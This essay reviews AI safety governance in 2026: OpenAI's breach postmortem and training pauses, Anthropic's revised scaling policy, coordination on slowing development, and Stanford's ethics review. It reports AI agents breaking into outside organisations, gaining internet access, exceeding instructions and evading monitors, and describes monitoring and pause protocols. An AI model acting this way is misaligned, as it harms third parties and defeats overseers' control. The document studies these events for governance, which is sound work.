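In *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI closely, complains that the company's explanation is too shallow and contains essentially none of its employees' reasoning. This is a serious omission for anyone judging the company's priorities. The on-call staff may have misjudged the danger, felt that they lacked the authority to stop the evaluation, or worried about delaying it, and each explanation would call for a different remedy.

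Outside pressure grew after the breach. In July, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter calling for slower development, and in August Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena. Regulators' reach may still be limited. Constantin points out that Europe's incident-reporting rules may not apply to the model that did most of the damage, which OpenAI used only for internal research.

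### Two pauses and a shelved release

OpenAI restricted its own work four times between July and September. Most of the restrictions concerned reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, or inference, which means running a trained model.

| When | What OpenAI held back | Reason it gave | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | Frontier model runs in research clusters that could execute code or use tools with internet access | The Hugging Face breach | Limited code execution returned fairly quickly, other work case by case |
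| Announced 18 August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | The breach, and evidence that a new model called Astra might have Critical hacking abilities | Two weeks |
| September | Reinforcement learning and internal inference of its frontier models | A research model had gained limited internet access | 11 days |
| 28 September | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model "didn't quite meet the bar" | A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out 50 days later |

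The August restrictions applied to only part of OpenAI's work. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued. The largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold when OpenAI announced the pause. The restrictions therefore mostly affected future models, and customers could keep using the current ones.

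OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that the company's new security standards caused "great cost and delays" to research, but doesn't quantify them. It does give a figure for monitoring, which now uses computing power equal to about 20% of the inference it covers. For example, if the monitored work took up 30% of OpenAI's inference capacity, monitoring would need another 6%.

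The figure happens to match the Superalignment promise of 2023, but that promise was for a fixed amount of computing power, which became a smaller share of the total as OpenAI grew. Monitoring costs should rise roughly in line with the work that OpenAI monitors. They are also harder to put off, because the company now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which its more capable models use tools.

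OpenAI also changed its response to alerts. When the system detects a likely violation of an important security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. People well below the chief executive now have a duty to stop work when they are unsure, and they no longer have to prove a danger first.

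Many projects could not resume until engineers had moved them to more secure environments. OpenAI says it gave priority to work on safety and on alignment, which means making AI systems behave as intended. In 2024, Leike had complained that his team struggled to get computing power at all.

The Critical rule in the 2025 framework helps explain the August pause. On 7 August, OpenAI determined that Astra might have Critical hacking abilities, and the rule therefore required safeguards during development, even if there had never been a breach. OpenAI was also rewriting the framework at the time, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). A company that writes its own rules can tighten them after an accident but can also loosen them later, as Adler's criticism of the 2025 revision shows.

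The September pause began around the 20th, and news reports link it to different events. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, attributes it to the research model's internet access. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) says it followed OpenAI's disclosure that agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by accessing government websites without authorisation. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

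OpenAI resumed training on 1 October and explained its decision in a statement about three weeks later. During the pause, it had used teams of agents to attack its defences, and its engineers fixed the previously unknown weaknesses they found. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the statement, in which the company said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. That is a fairly modest assurance, since there could still be routes that take more effort to exploit.

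OpenAI set the condition for ending the pause and decided when it had met that condition. Two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, had separately found weaknesses during an earlier review and said in October that they had not verified the company's fixes. On 28 September, three days before training resumed, OpenAI had argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It was still working on a framework for this, and described full safety cases, the detailed arguments about risk that aviation and nuclear companies prepare, as an aspiration.

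OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra on the same day. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. Beaumont reports that the concerns came from the company's own researchers. The decision is better evidence that OpenAI prioritised safety than an ordinary delay would be, because the company gave a specific reason at the time that concerned the model's conduct. OpenAI said much less publicly about what its engineers changed before it released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, so outsiders can't easily judge whether the successor solved the problem.

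### Did OpenAI learn, or react to public harm?

One reading of 2026 is that OpenAI learned from a serious mistake and gave up time and money as a result. The two training pauses lasted about 25 days, or 7% of a year, although each stopped only part of its work. The company took on a large monitoring bill and told staff to stop work when they could not rule out a real threat. It also reviewed its agents' past activity and informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised actions, which exposed it to complaints and possibly to legal claims.

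The contrast between June and September is good evidence for this reading. In June, staff knew that agents were behaving suspiciously on the network but let the evaluation run. In September, one model gained limited internet access, and OpenAI halted training of its most capable models even though it had contained the incident. The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra also fits, since the company acted before any customer had used the model.

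The timing supports a less flattering reading, that safety became a priority only after the public had seen the harm. OpenAI's staff knew in May that agents were reaching the internet, but the company stopped the relevant work only after those agents had broken into another business. By the time it announced the August pause, employees, journalists and officials were asking questions. This reading also fits the events of 2024, when there had been no comparable public disaster and the Superalignment team received less computing power than it had been explicitly promised, then closed.

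The breach changed several inputs to the decision rule at once. Managers learned more about how much harm their agents could do and how much precautions might help. The breach also increased outside pressure by raising the penalty for doing nothing. Within weeks, the Astra finding gave OpenAI a further reason to slow down under its own policy. Because all of this happened in one summer, nobody can say confidently how much each factor contributed.

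The second reading better explains when OpenAI acted, while the first helps to explain how far it went. OpenAI says it accepted a continuing burden that most outsiders would not have known to ask for, whereas a company that cared only about its reputation could have announced a short pause and left its internal monitoring much as it was. But the 20% figure and the new alert rules come from the company's own account. They had been in place for only a few months by the end of 2026, and the earlier Superalignment promise lasted less than a year.

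OpenAI faced a harder decision by November. OpenAI and Anthropic employees told Axios that some unreleased models were more capable than anything on sale and harder to control in internal tests. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), a Brazilian report on the Axios story, lists two options under discussion: keeping future models inside the companies, or stopping the training of even more advanced ones. On 22 November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called for a limit on the most powerful systems until reliable ways of controlling them exist. On 30 November Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people an AI system could become, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). OpenAI had not committed to stopping. If it held back such a model before an accident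 forced it to, that would be much stronger evidence of a change in priorities than a pause that followed a breach.

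## Anthropic's pledge to pause and its removal

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began in 2021 when a group left OpenAI to start a company that would put more weight on safety. The founders included experienced safety researchers, so Anthropic had the conviction and expertise that many organisations lack. It also had to compete with OpenAI and Google for money and customers. Its record is therefore a good test of how far a company that wants to put safety first can do so while its rivals carry on.

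### What Anthropic promised in 2023

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first safety framework of its kind. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI.

The policy defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each level would require, which Anthropic called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). If a model was about to reach a level before the matching safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause development and release until they were.

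ASL-3, for example, applies to models that could significantly help someone with a basic technical education make a chemical or biological weapon. It includes filters that block dangerous answers and security against theft of the model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy. Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low.

The original 2023 version of the pledge let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The 2024 version also let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer reached one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. This weakened the pledge considerably, because careless rivals are much more likely than global emergencies.

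Many people still thought the promise was binding. Holden Karnofsky, who helped devise the idea of such policies in 2023 and later led the rewrite at Anthropic, accepts in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that Anthropic is responsible for that impression.

### What version 3.0 changed

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026. It separated what the company will do whatever its competitors do, such as keeping its ASL-3 protections, from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic wrote of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". They include security strong enough to stop state-backed attackers from stealing model weights, which Anthropic had previously presented as its own commitment. Williams and Freund point out that version 3.0 did not lower any safeguard already in place.

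Anthropic still promises to delay its work in some situations involving "highly capable" models. For now, that term means models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Does it promise to delay? |
|---|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor is close | To make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, while it believes it has a significant lead |
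| It has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can contain the risk | To match or exceed their safety measures | Yes, until it matches them |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |
| Competitors are close behind and have weak safeguards | To publish its assessment of the risks and its reasons for going ahead | No |

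Anthropic would feel the most pressure to cut corners in a close race with careless rivals, and it no longer promises to pause in that case. If it thinks the industry's risk is high but goes ahead partly because rivals pose similar risks, it must publish a comparison with those rivals and report what it did to encourage regulation. The company's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. The trust's members own no shares in Anthropic and help choose its board.

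Other parts of the policy give outsiders more information. Every three to six months Anthropic publishes a Risk Report, which also covers models it uses only internally if they pose significant extra risks. It sets public goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap but does not treat them as hard commitments. Anthropic also promises that any non-disparagement agreement will leave staff free to raise safety concerns and to reveal that the agreement exists. Until 2024, OpenAI's exit terms prevented departing staff from doing either. In April 2026 Anthropic amended the policy so that the trust can request outside review of a Risk Report and approve the choice of reviewers.

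### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic's main argument was that the danger depends on what all developers do. If the careful ones pause and the others don't, the developers with the weakest safeguards set the pace, and the careful ones can no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic conceded that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

Karnofsky also argues, more convincingly, that the old policy was distorting Anthropic's judgement of its own models. The company's leaders thought its models had a reasonable chance of crossing the next thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to build the required security in that time without pausing, possibly for years, or slowing down almost as much. The people assessing a model therefore knew that finding dangerous abilities would be extremely damaging to their employer. Karnofsky felt enormous pressure to conclude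 that the models lacked these abilities, although he doesn't believe that Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions.

Karnofsky also doubts that a pause would have persuaded anyone else to act. Developers can spend a long time in what he calls a grey zone, where they cannot show that a risk is low but have no compelling evidence that it is high. Anthropic was still in that position more than nine months after activating ASL-3, even though it had run a randomised controlled trial on the question. He thinks that if Anthropic had stopped work on such evidence, outsiders would mostly have accused it of crying wolf.

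Karnofsky does credit the old policy with making Anthropic's models much harder to trick into helping with biological weapons. That work needed help from many teams with other priorities, and the policy made it a public goal that leaders supported. Staff who wanted to weaken a filter knew they would have to explain the change in the next public report. The responsible AI advocates whom Duran and colleagues interviewed often lacked this kind of support. Karnofsky thinks the policy worked mostly because people feared embarrassment, and that more realistic goals can preserve that fear without the threat of a pause.

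### The case against the change

A pledge to pause is most valuable when pausing would be expensive, and Anthropic withdrew its pledge when its leaders thought they might soon have to keep it. Williams and Freund argue that the withdrawal makes the company more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking a public pledge would have attracted scrutiny and perhaps regulators. Anthropic will attract less if it publishes a report admitting a high risk and justifying the release. A pause would also have shown governments that Anthropic believed its own warnings, because few companies would give up that much revenue for show.

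Anthropic could instead have dealt with the pressure on its assessors by letting outsiders decide when a model had crossed a threshold, while keeping the pause as the consequence. Version 3.0 requires an outside review only when a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out information that a safety researcher would need. Otherwise Anthropic largely sets its own goals and judges its own progress. Williams and Freund suggest that it could at least have promised a minimum level of staff or spending for the Roadmap. They also worry that companies that copied the original policy will now weaken their own without becoming more open.

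Karnofsky answers that a company which made the pledge for appearances would have dropped it anyway once it became a burden. Williams and Freund are fairly positive about the rewrite, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause and prefer honesty to a promise it wouldn't keep. That is a sensible reason to prefer the new text, but it also means that the industry's best-known promise to stop probably protected the public less than it appeared to.

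### Whether a company can stop

The debate over the wording leaves out whether a company could pause if it wanted to. *“Carefully Bootstrapped Alignment” is organizationally hard*, an essay for people who run AI companies, raises this problem about a popular plan for developing AI safely. Under the plan, a company builds a weak AI system, uses it to find ways of aligning a stronger one, and keeps each new system under control as it gradually makes its systems more powerful. If the next system would be too dangerous, the company has to stop until it has a better method. The plan therefore needs a company that can stop, as well as technical methods that work.

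This condition is demanding because someone has to notice a warning that may be subtle, and their report has to reach people with the authority to act. Managers with launch dates then have to accept the decision to pause. If the pause lasts for years, engineers who joined to build new models may leave for a rival, and investors may lose patience. OpenAI's response to its early warnings in 2026 showed that a company can't develop these habits in the week it needs them.

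At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during misconfigured evaluations. Its 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, described halting external cyber evaluations and pausing its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. The company also moved about 150 engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Anthropic gave up research time and skilled labour to do this. Version 3.0 promised delays only in the situations shown in the table, so the company seems to have stopped on its own judgement rather than because a rule required it.

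However, these pauses were an easier test than the one the essay discusses, which is a long halt to the main project when nothing has visibly gone wrong. Anthropic stopped part of its work for weeks, after incidents that had already become public and while OpenAI was restricting its own training.

Anthropic came closer to that with Mythos, one of its most capable models. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* cites a post in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the company had held the model back from February to June 2026. He thought the company had probably lost a large part of its several-month lead as a result. That would be a substantial sacrifice, though the estimate is his own.

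### Two companies that would slow down together

Suppose two equally advanced companies, A and B, are each deciding whether to slow down for six months. If both do, each gains $2 billion, because the lower risk of a disaster is worth more to it than the delay costs. A company that slows down alone loses $4 billion. Its rival gains $1 billion of the lost business, and smaller firms take the rest. If neither slows down, neither gains or loses anything.

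| | B slows down | B carries on |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | A gains $2 billion, B gains $2 billion | A loses $4 billion, B gains $1 billion |
| A carries on | A gains $1 billion, B loses $4 billion | No change for either |

Company A would slow down if it knew that B would, since $2 billion is more than $1 billion. If it expects B to carry on, it does better by carrying on too. B is in the same position, so both may keep going even though each would rather they both slowed down.

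If A thinks B will slow down with probability p, A expects to gain 2p − 4(1 − p) billion dollars by slowing down and p billion by carrying on. Slowing down is therefore better for A only when p is above 80%. Sincere statements from B may not make A that confident, but inspectors who can see what B is doing might.

Inspection isn't enough if the reward for carrying on alone is larger, say $3 billion of business. Each company would then carry on even if it were certain that the other was slowing down. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by refusing to cooperate whatever the other does, although both would be better off if they both cooperated. A $5 billion fine for carrying on would solve the problem by making slowing down the better choice whatever the other company did.

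Karnofsky denied that the industry was in a prisoner's dilemma in early 2026. He thought that some companies not far behind the leaders would see any pause as an opportunity rather than a warning. Such a company may not want even a joint slowdown.

### The staff letter

Employees of the frontier developers described the same problem in a July 2026 open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for controlling the pace of AI development.

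The letter's signatories asked for the ability to slow down later, not for an immediate slowdown, as Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. Much of the coverage made the letter sound less cautious than it was, including CNN's story *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026).

More than 1,200 people eventually signed. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* lists Amodei and four other Anthropic co-founders among them, along with OpenAI's chief scientist and senior staff from Google DeepMind and Meta. Some signed despite doubts. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but preferred having a plan to a panicked response in a crisis.

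Most of these people risked little by signing, since OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who now works at Thinking Machines, valued the letter because it made it common knowledge that coordination might be needed. In the example, this would make A think B is more likely to be willing to slow down, but A would still need some way to check that B had slowed down.

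### Amodei's plan

In September, Amodei proposed a way to check. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons for slowing the growth of AI capabilities. AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face had shown how a large group of AI systems could pursue a goal nobody had given them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group might be able to take over much of the internet. He had thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, but he believed current models would let them make good use of an extra year or two.

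Amodei's plan had three steps. First, each frontier developer would admit embedded evaluators, which Anthropic committed to do regardless of its rivals. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help because some forms of coordination raise legal problems. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, including China. Amodei wanted companies to take enough time to make their models safe, and outsiders to confirm that they had, but he did not propose to halt training.

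The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind expressed support. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown, while China's Global Times accused Amodei of trying to hold back Chinese AI through "regulatory monopolies". Without the two governments, the second step has little legal force and the third can't happen.

Some critics objected that the plan would help the leading companies. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that the commercial race is dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning it and preparing to go public. If every company slows down equally, the leader keeps its lead. New rules can also cost a small company proportionally more than a large one. Karpf therefore asks whether anyone should let the industry police itself, even if Amodei's concern is genuine.

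Anthropic's other positions are some evidence against a purely selfish motive. Version 3.0 recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary compliance work. In November Amodei argued that states should remain free to pass stricter laws than the federal government, and that complying with AI regulation should not protect a company from lawsuits. A company seeking only to protect its position would probably want the opposite on both points. Still, a rule can be good for the public and profitable for the company that proposes it, so Karpf's question of who should decide the pace remains open.

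The other main objection is that a call for restraint cannot bind competitors. Rival chief executives commit to very little by supporting it publicly, and a company that stays outside an agreement can gain from everyone else's caution. Amodei seems to accept much of this. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) outlines a law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and limit how fast AI improves itself. This proposal goes some way towards the stronger push for regulation that Williams and Freund had wanted.

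A law might still produce more paperwork than safety. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz supports compulsory risk reports but doesn't see how to word the requirement to stop an unwilling company from gaming it.

### What Anthropic did alone

Anthropic also slowed some of its own work that autumn without waiting for a law. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that it postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models. Amodei said that no safety incident had prompted the training delay, which had helped the company find and fix more than 18,000 security issues. If that is right, Anthropic slowed down before an accident forced it to, although Karnofsky had not expected a safety policy to make any frontier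 developer slow down significantly.

Tech Trenches is sceptical because nobody outside the company can check either date. It also notes that Anthropic kept releasing the products that bring in revenue, including new models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. The article says Anthropic's share prospectus had already disclosed a training delay of more than a month. Because a false statement there would carry legal risk, the author accepts that the company probably did postpone something.

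Anthropic also promised that for 14 days after training each new frontier model, it would not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He makes what he considers an optimistic assumption, that six more generations of Claude would come between the start of rapid self-improvement and extremely dangerous capabilities. Six waits of 14 days would add at most 84 days, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would add roughly 12 to 18 months.

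The gap between the two figures fits the two-company example. Anthropic has accepted a short delay by itself and wants a law to impose the longer one on everyone. It says it may lengthen the 14 days over time and will postpone training beyond January if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security.

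## Universities, research incentives and Stanford's ethics review

Amodei runs Anthropic and could postpone the training of its next model, but a university president has no comparable power over research. Professors mostly choose their own subjects, guided by who will fund the work, where they can publish it and what will help them or their students get a job. A university can therefore announce that AI safety matters without changing what its computer scientists work on.

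### Who decides what gets studied

Funders have the most direct influence, and many ask applicants how their research will affect society. The US National Science Foundation (NSF), for example, judges proposals on their "broader impacts" as well as their intellectual merit. But the criteria mostly ask about benefits, so applicants have little incentive to mention possible harms, as *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) points out. A researcher who admits that a project could help someone build a weapon gives reviewers a reason to reject it, while a competitor who doesn't mention such a risk probably loses nothing.

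Conferences matter because most leading AI research appears there. NeurIPS, one of the largest, adopted ethics guidelines in 2021. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (2026) reports that, of more than 9,000 papers submitted that year, the organisers accepted several with ethical conditions and rejected one on ethical grounds. In 2023 the organisers of another conference, ICLR, screened 190 papers with ethics flags. Conference review also comes after researchers have chosen their data, built the model and run the experiments, though reviewers can still ask for a paragraph about the risks.

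Hiring committees look at where candidates have published, and papers in prestigious single-field journals usually count most. Staff who run ethics programmes at Stanford told The Stanford Daily that this makes interdisciplinary work difficult. This is a particular problem for AI safety because a study of how chatbots manipulate people may need a psychologist as well as a computer scientist, and the best journals in both fields may reject it.

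These incentives help explain why safety is a small part of AI research. The Emerging Technology Observatory, a data project at Georgetown University, estimated that safety research made up about 2% of AI papers from 2017 to 2022. The number of safety papers was growing quickly, but the rest of the field was growing too. The estimate depends on what counts as safety research and is several years old.

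Universities also have fewer resources for AI research than companies do. In 2021 the US government spent $1.5 billion on academic AI research outside defence, and Google spent about as much on DeepMind alone, according to Just Security. Academic institutions released most machine learning models in 2014, but in 2022 industry released all but three of the dozens of significant models that Stanford's AI Index tracked. The average industry model in 2021 was 29 times the size of the average academic one, according to a 2023 article in *Science* by Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson. Some safety research needs little computing power, but a university team can't easily study dangers that appear only in the largest models unless a company gives it access.

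Many researchers have moved to industry for the money. About 20% of new AI PhDs went into industry two decades ago, compared with around 70% by the early 2020s. The number of university AI faculty hardly rose after 2006, while research jobs in industry grew eightfold. When an academic leaves to join a company's safety team, the public loses an independent expert and students lose a possible supervisor, though the field as a whole may lose nothing because the researcher is still working on safety.

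### What AI experts know about safety

Expertise in AI doesn't guarantee knowledge of AI safety. Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). Most (78%) agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate steps, such as avoiding being switched off. This idea is basic to arguments that a capable AI system could be hard to control.

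The experts fell into two broad groups, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and one that saw it as a potentially uncontrollable agent. Those least concerned about safety were also the least familiar with its concepts. Field takes this as a reason to start by explaining the concepts clearly.

That would help if experts are unconcerned because they haven't met the arguments. It would help less if experts who are already worried tend to read more about the subject and so learn its vocabulary. A survey at one point in time can't separate these explanations, and some experts may know the idea without the name. Even so, experts like these review papers, assess grant proposals and teach the students who later take jobs in companies, where staff report too little training. A reviewer who has never come across a problem is likely to underrate a paper that tries to solve it.

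### Barriers for researchers who already work on safety

Researchers who do know the field face more practical problems. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17 about research with human participants, which includes interviews, surveys and experiments on how AI affects people. Such work matters for policy because tests on a model alone can't show whether people come to depend on it or believe its falsehoods. One policy manager said that the studies needed for AI policy don't exist yet.

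Respondents rated how much each barrier had affected them, from 0 (not at all) to 4 (highly):

| Barrier | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Lack of time | 2.6 |
| Lack of funding | 2.3 |
| Lack of participants | 1.8 |
| Lack of collaborators | 1.7 |
| Effect on publications | 1.0 |
| Effect on career | 0.9 |

Expense and delay explain much of this. One interviewee had planned a neuroscience experiment on how people work with AI, at a cost of about $300,000, but had to drop it after losing a major grant. Another put the cost of a purely computational paper at less than $1,000, which presumably leaves out salaries. A researcher running large studies with people wanted to return to benchmarks, the standard tests for models, because they produce a good result in a few months. Finding participants adds to the delay. Health researchers had trouble reaching medical specialists, and one team had to recruit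 several times because of fraudulent respondents.

The low rating for career effects is surprising, given how much academics depend on publications. The sample may partly explain it, because Bo and colleagues recruited mainly from people who had attended a conference on safe and ethical AI, and anyone whom career pressure had pushed out of the field was unlikely to answer. Some cases were also severe despite the low average. A theoretical researcher avoided studies with people because she feared that colleagues would dismiss such work as "woman" research. One PhD student, whose supervisor cared only about improving benchmark scores, planned to slip safety questions into a thesis that still looked like ordinary AI research.

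Technical researchers rated human studies as less useful than social scientists did and collaborated less often with other disciplines. Some of their doubts were reasonable, since several interviewees thought that existing experiments were poorly designed and that companies update models too fast for studies to keep up. However, researchers in every discipline said they would value doing more of this work, and a lack of resources held them back more than a lack of interest.

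### How Stanford attached a condition to grants

A university that can't order its professors to consider safety may still be able to make doing so a condition of something they want. In 2020 Stanford University set up the Ethics and Society Review, which withholds grant money until a panel has considered a project's risks to society.

Most American universities already had institutional review boards (IRBs), which protect the people researchers study. Under federal rules, these boards should not consider the long-range effects of applying the research findings. A project that trains a surveillance model on existing images may need no IRB approval, because it has no participants to protect. Stanford's new review covers the people such a model might later harm.

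Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, describe the process, which they designed with a grant programme at Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI):

1. Researchers submit a short statement with their grant proposal. It sets out the risks to society, to particular groups and to other countries, the principles that researchers in the field should follow to reduce those risks, and how the project applies them.
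2. The funder judges the scientific merit of all proposals and passes on only those it wants to fund.
3. At least two panel members read each proposal, one from a related field and one with a different perspective. They write comments and score their concern from 1 to 5. The researchers see the comments but not the scores.
4. The panel meets to discuss the most worrying proposals. It either recommends funding or asks the researchers to respond, and the exchange continues until the panel is satisfied.
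5. The panel sends its recommendation to the funder, which makes the final decision.

The review requires researchers to describe what their project will do about each risk because, in early statements, they often named a risk and then argued that it was unlikely.

The panel reviewed 41 proposals in its first year. It asked for a response on all six large grants and 10 of the 35 smaller "seed" grants, a total of 16 proposals (39%). Three of the seed proposals went through several rounds. The panel eventually supported all 41.

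One of the large grants was for AI tutoring systems. The panel asked whether schools would use the research to replace teachers, and whether a system rewarded for keeping students enrolled would concentrate on those least likely to drop out. The researchers agreed to design the system for classrooms with a teacher present, to test it with diverse groups of students and to work with experts on educational equality. On a smaller project to detect stress at work, the panel worried that employers would use the technology to monitor staff. That project's researchers promised to explain the technology's privacy protections, and why they mattered, in every paper they published on it.

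### What the researchers reported

Bernstein and colleagues surveyed researchers with seed grants and received answers from 23 of the 35 projects. All respondents were willing to go through the review again, and 58% said it had influenced the design of their project. Because the sample was small, Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review* gives a range of 37% to 77% for the 58% figure. Among respondents whose proposals the panel had not sent back, 37% would take part again only if they had to.

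Interviews with 16 researchers support a more cautious conclusion. Four could name something specific they had changed, and for two of them the change was significant. One team was considering making privacy its main research question, with smart buildings as just one application. Six others thought the review would affect their project but were at too early a stage to say how. Five saw no effect, and the last had already collected the data the panel asked about.

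These results probably make the review look better than it was. Its designers ran the evaluation, although they brought in outside researchers for the interviews. They had no comparison group and did not measure anyone's attitudes beforehand. A few researchers had applied for the grant because it included an ethics review. Still, the review was a real addition for most interviewees, since almost none had been through a structured ethics review of this kind before.

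The process also changed behaviour before the panel had read anything. One engineer's team spent two hours thinking of bad uses for its technology because it didn't want to embarrass itself in front of the panel. Karnofsky credited the same fear with much of the effect of Anthropic's safety policy, and here it motivated people whom no manager could have ordered to do the exercise.

By November 2024 the panel had reviewed more than 160 proposals from over 250 researchers, covering $67 million of research funding, according to a letter from Stanford HAI (2024) to the NSF. The letter did not include how many proposals the panel had sent back or opposed. Bias came up in 80% of HAI projects, deliberate misuse in 61% and worsening inequality in 60%. The risk of an AI system escaping its developers' control was not among the most common. The review therefore covers responsible AI broadly and addresses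 AI safety mainly through misuse.

The letter does describe one case that bears directly on catastrophic risk. Researchers wanted to build a model to predict how toxic new chemicals are, and realised while writing their statement that someone could use it to design poisons. They promised to monitor how people used the tool, but the panel urged them to do more. After consulting federal officials, companies and other scientists, the researchers concluded that the existing guidance was inadequate and came back to the panel for help. The panel then began developing a framework to prevent the misuse of AI in biomedicine.

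### Does the review become a formality?

Older forms of ethics review give good reason to worry about this. *Why research ethics should add retrospective review* (Dawson, Lignou and colleagues, 2019) argues that for some researchers ethics approval has become a box to tick before they can start. It proposes also reviewing projects after they finish. An IRB at least has legal rules to enforce, whereas Stanford's panel depends on persuasion and the funder's cooperation.

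The first-year results show where the review could become a formality. The panel recommended 25 seed grants without requiring the researchers to answer or act on the comments they received, even though in 18 of those cases its members had raised a risk that the researchers had missed. For example, one team planned to build models that analyse satellite images, and acknowledged that authoritarian governments might use them for surveillance. The panel replied that naming this danger did nothing to prevent it, but approved the project without requiring an answer.

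A bigger weakness is the follow-up after a project is funded. The original design called for the panel's concerns to come up again in each project's annual report. But Stanford HAI's *2026 Seed Grants* lists findings, impact, future plans and publications among the contents of the final report, and doesn't mention the promises researchers made to the panel. If nobody checks those promises, a team could design its tutoring system for classrooms without teachers after all. Dawson and colleagues' proposal would address this problem, because reviewers would look at what the team had built.

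Some features of Stanford's review make box-ticking harder. The panel writes comments on each project instead of using a checklist, and researchers have to answer specific questions when it has concerns. The European Union's Horizon 2020 research programme relied more on forms. Applicants filled in a checklist of ethical issues and had to write an ethics annex only if they declared an issue, according to *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020*. Experts could still examine the proposal themselves, but applicants had less reason to think hard about it first. Stanford's researchers have asked for more structure, including examples and a list of common problems. That would help newcomers but also make it easier to copy an acceptable answer.

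### Does it limit academic freedom?

Scholars in the humanities and social sciences have complained about ethics committees for decades. Schrag (2011) collects their main arguments, including that committees impose silly restrictions, lack expertise in the research they judge and apply principles that don't suit it. Hammersley (2023), in *Social research is being stymied by excessive ethical oversight*, argues that rules designed for medicine distort or prevent studies that pose no risk to anyone. Good Science Project's *How institutional review boards threaten groundbreaking research in higher ed* accuses the boards of drifting from protecting participants to policing ideas. It cites a public-records project that a board delayed for almost a year.

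These critics were writing about IRBs, but their argument about ideas applies more strongly to a panel that judges effects on society. People disagree much more about what is good for society than about whether a drug trial is safe. In the tutoring project, for example, designing the system for classrooms with a teacher protects jobs, but it also discourages the team from finding out how well students learn without one, which some countries with too few teachers might want to know.

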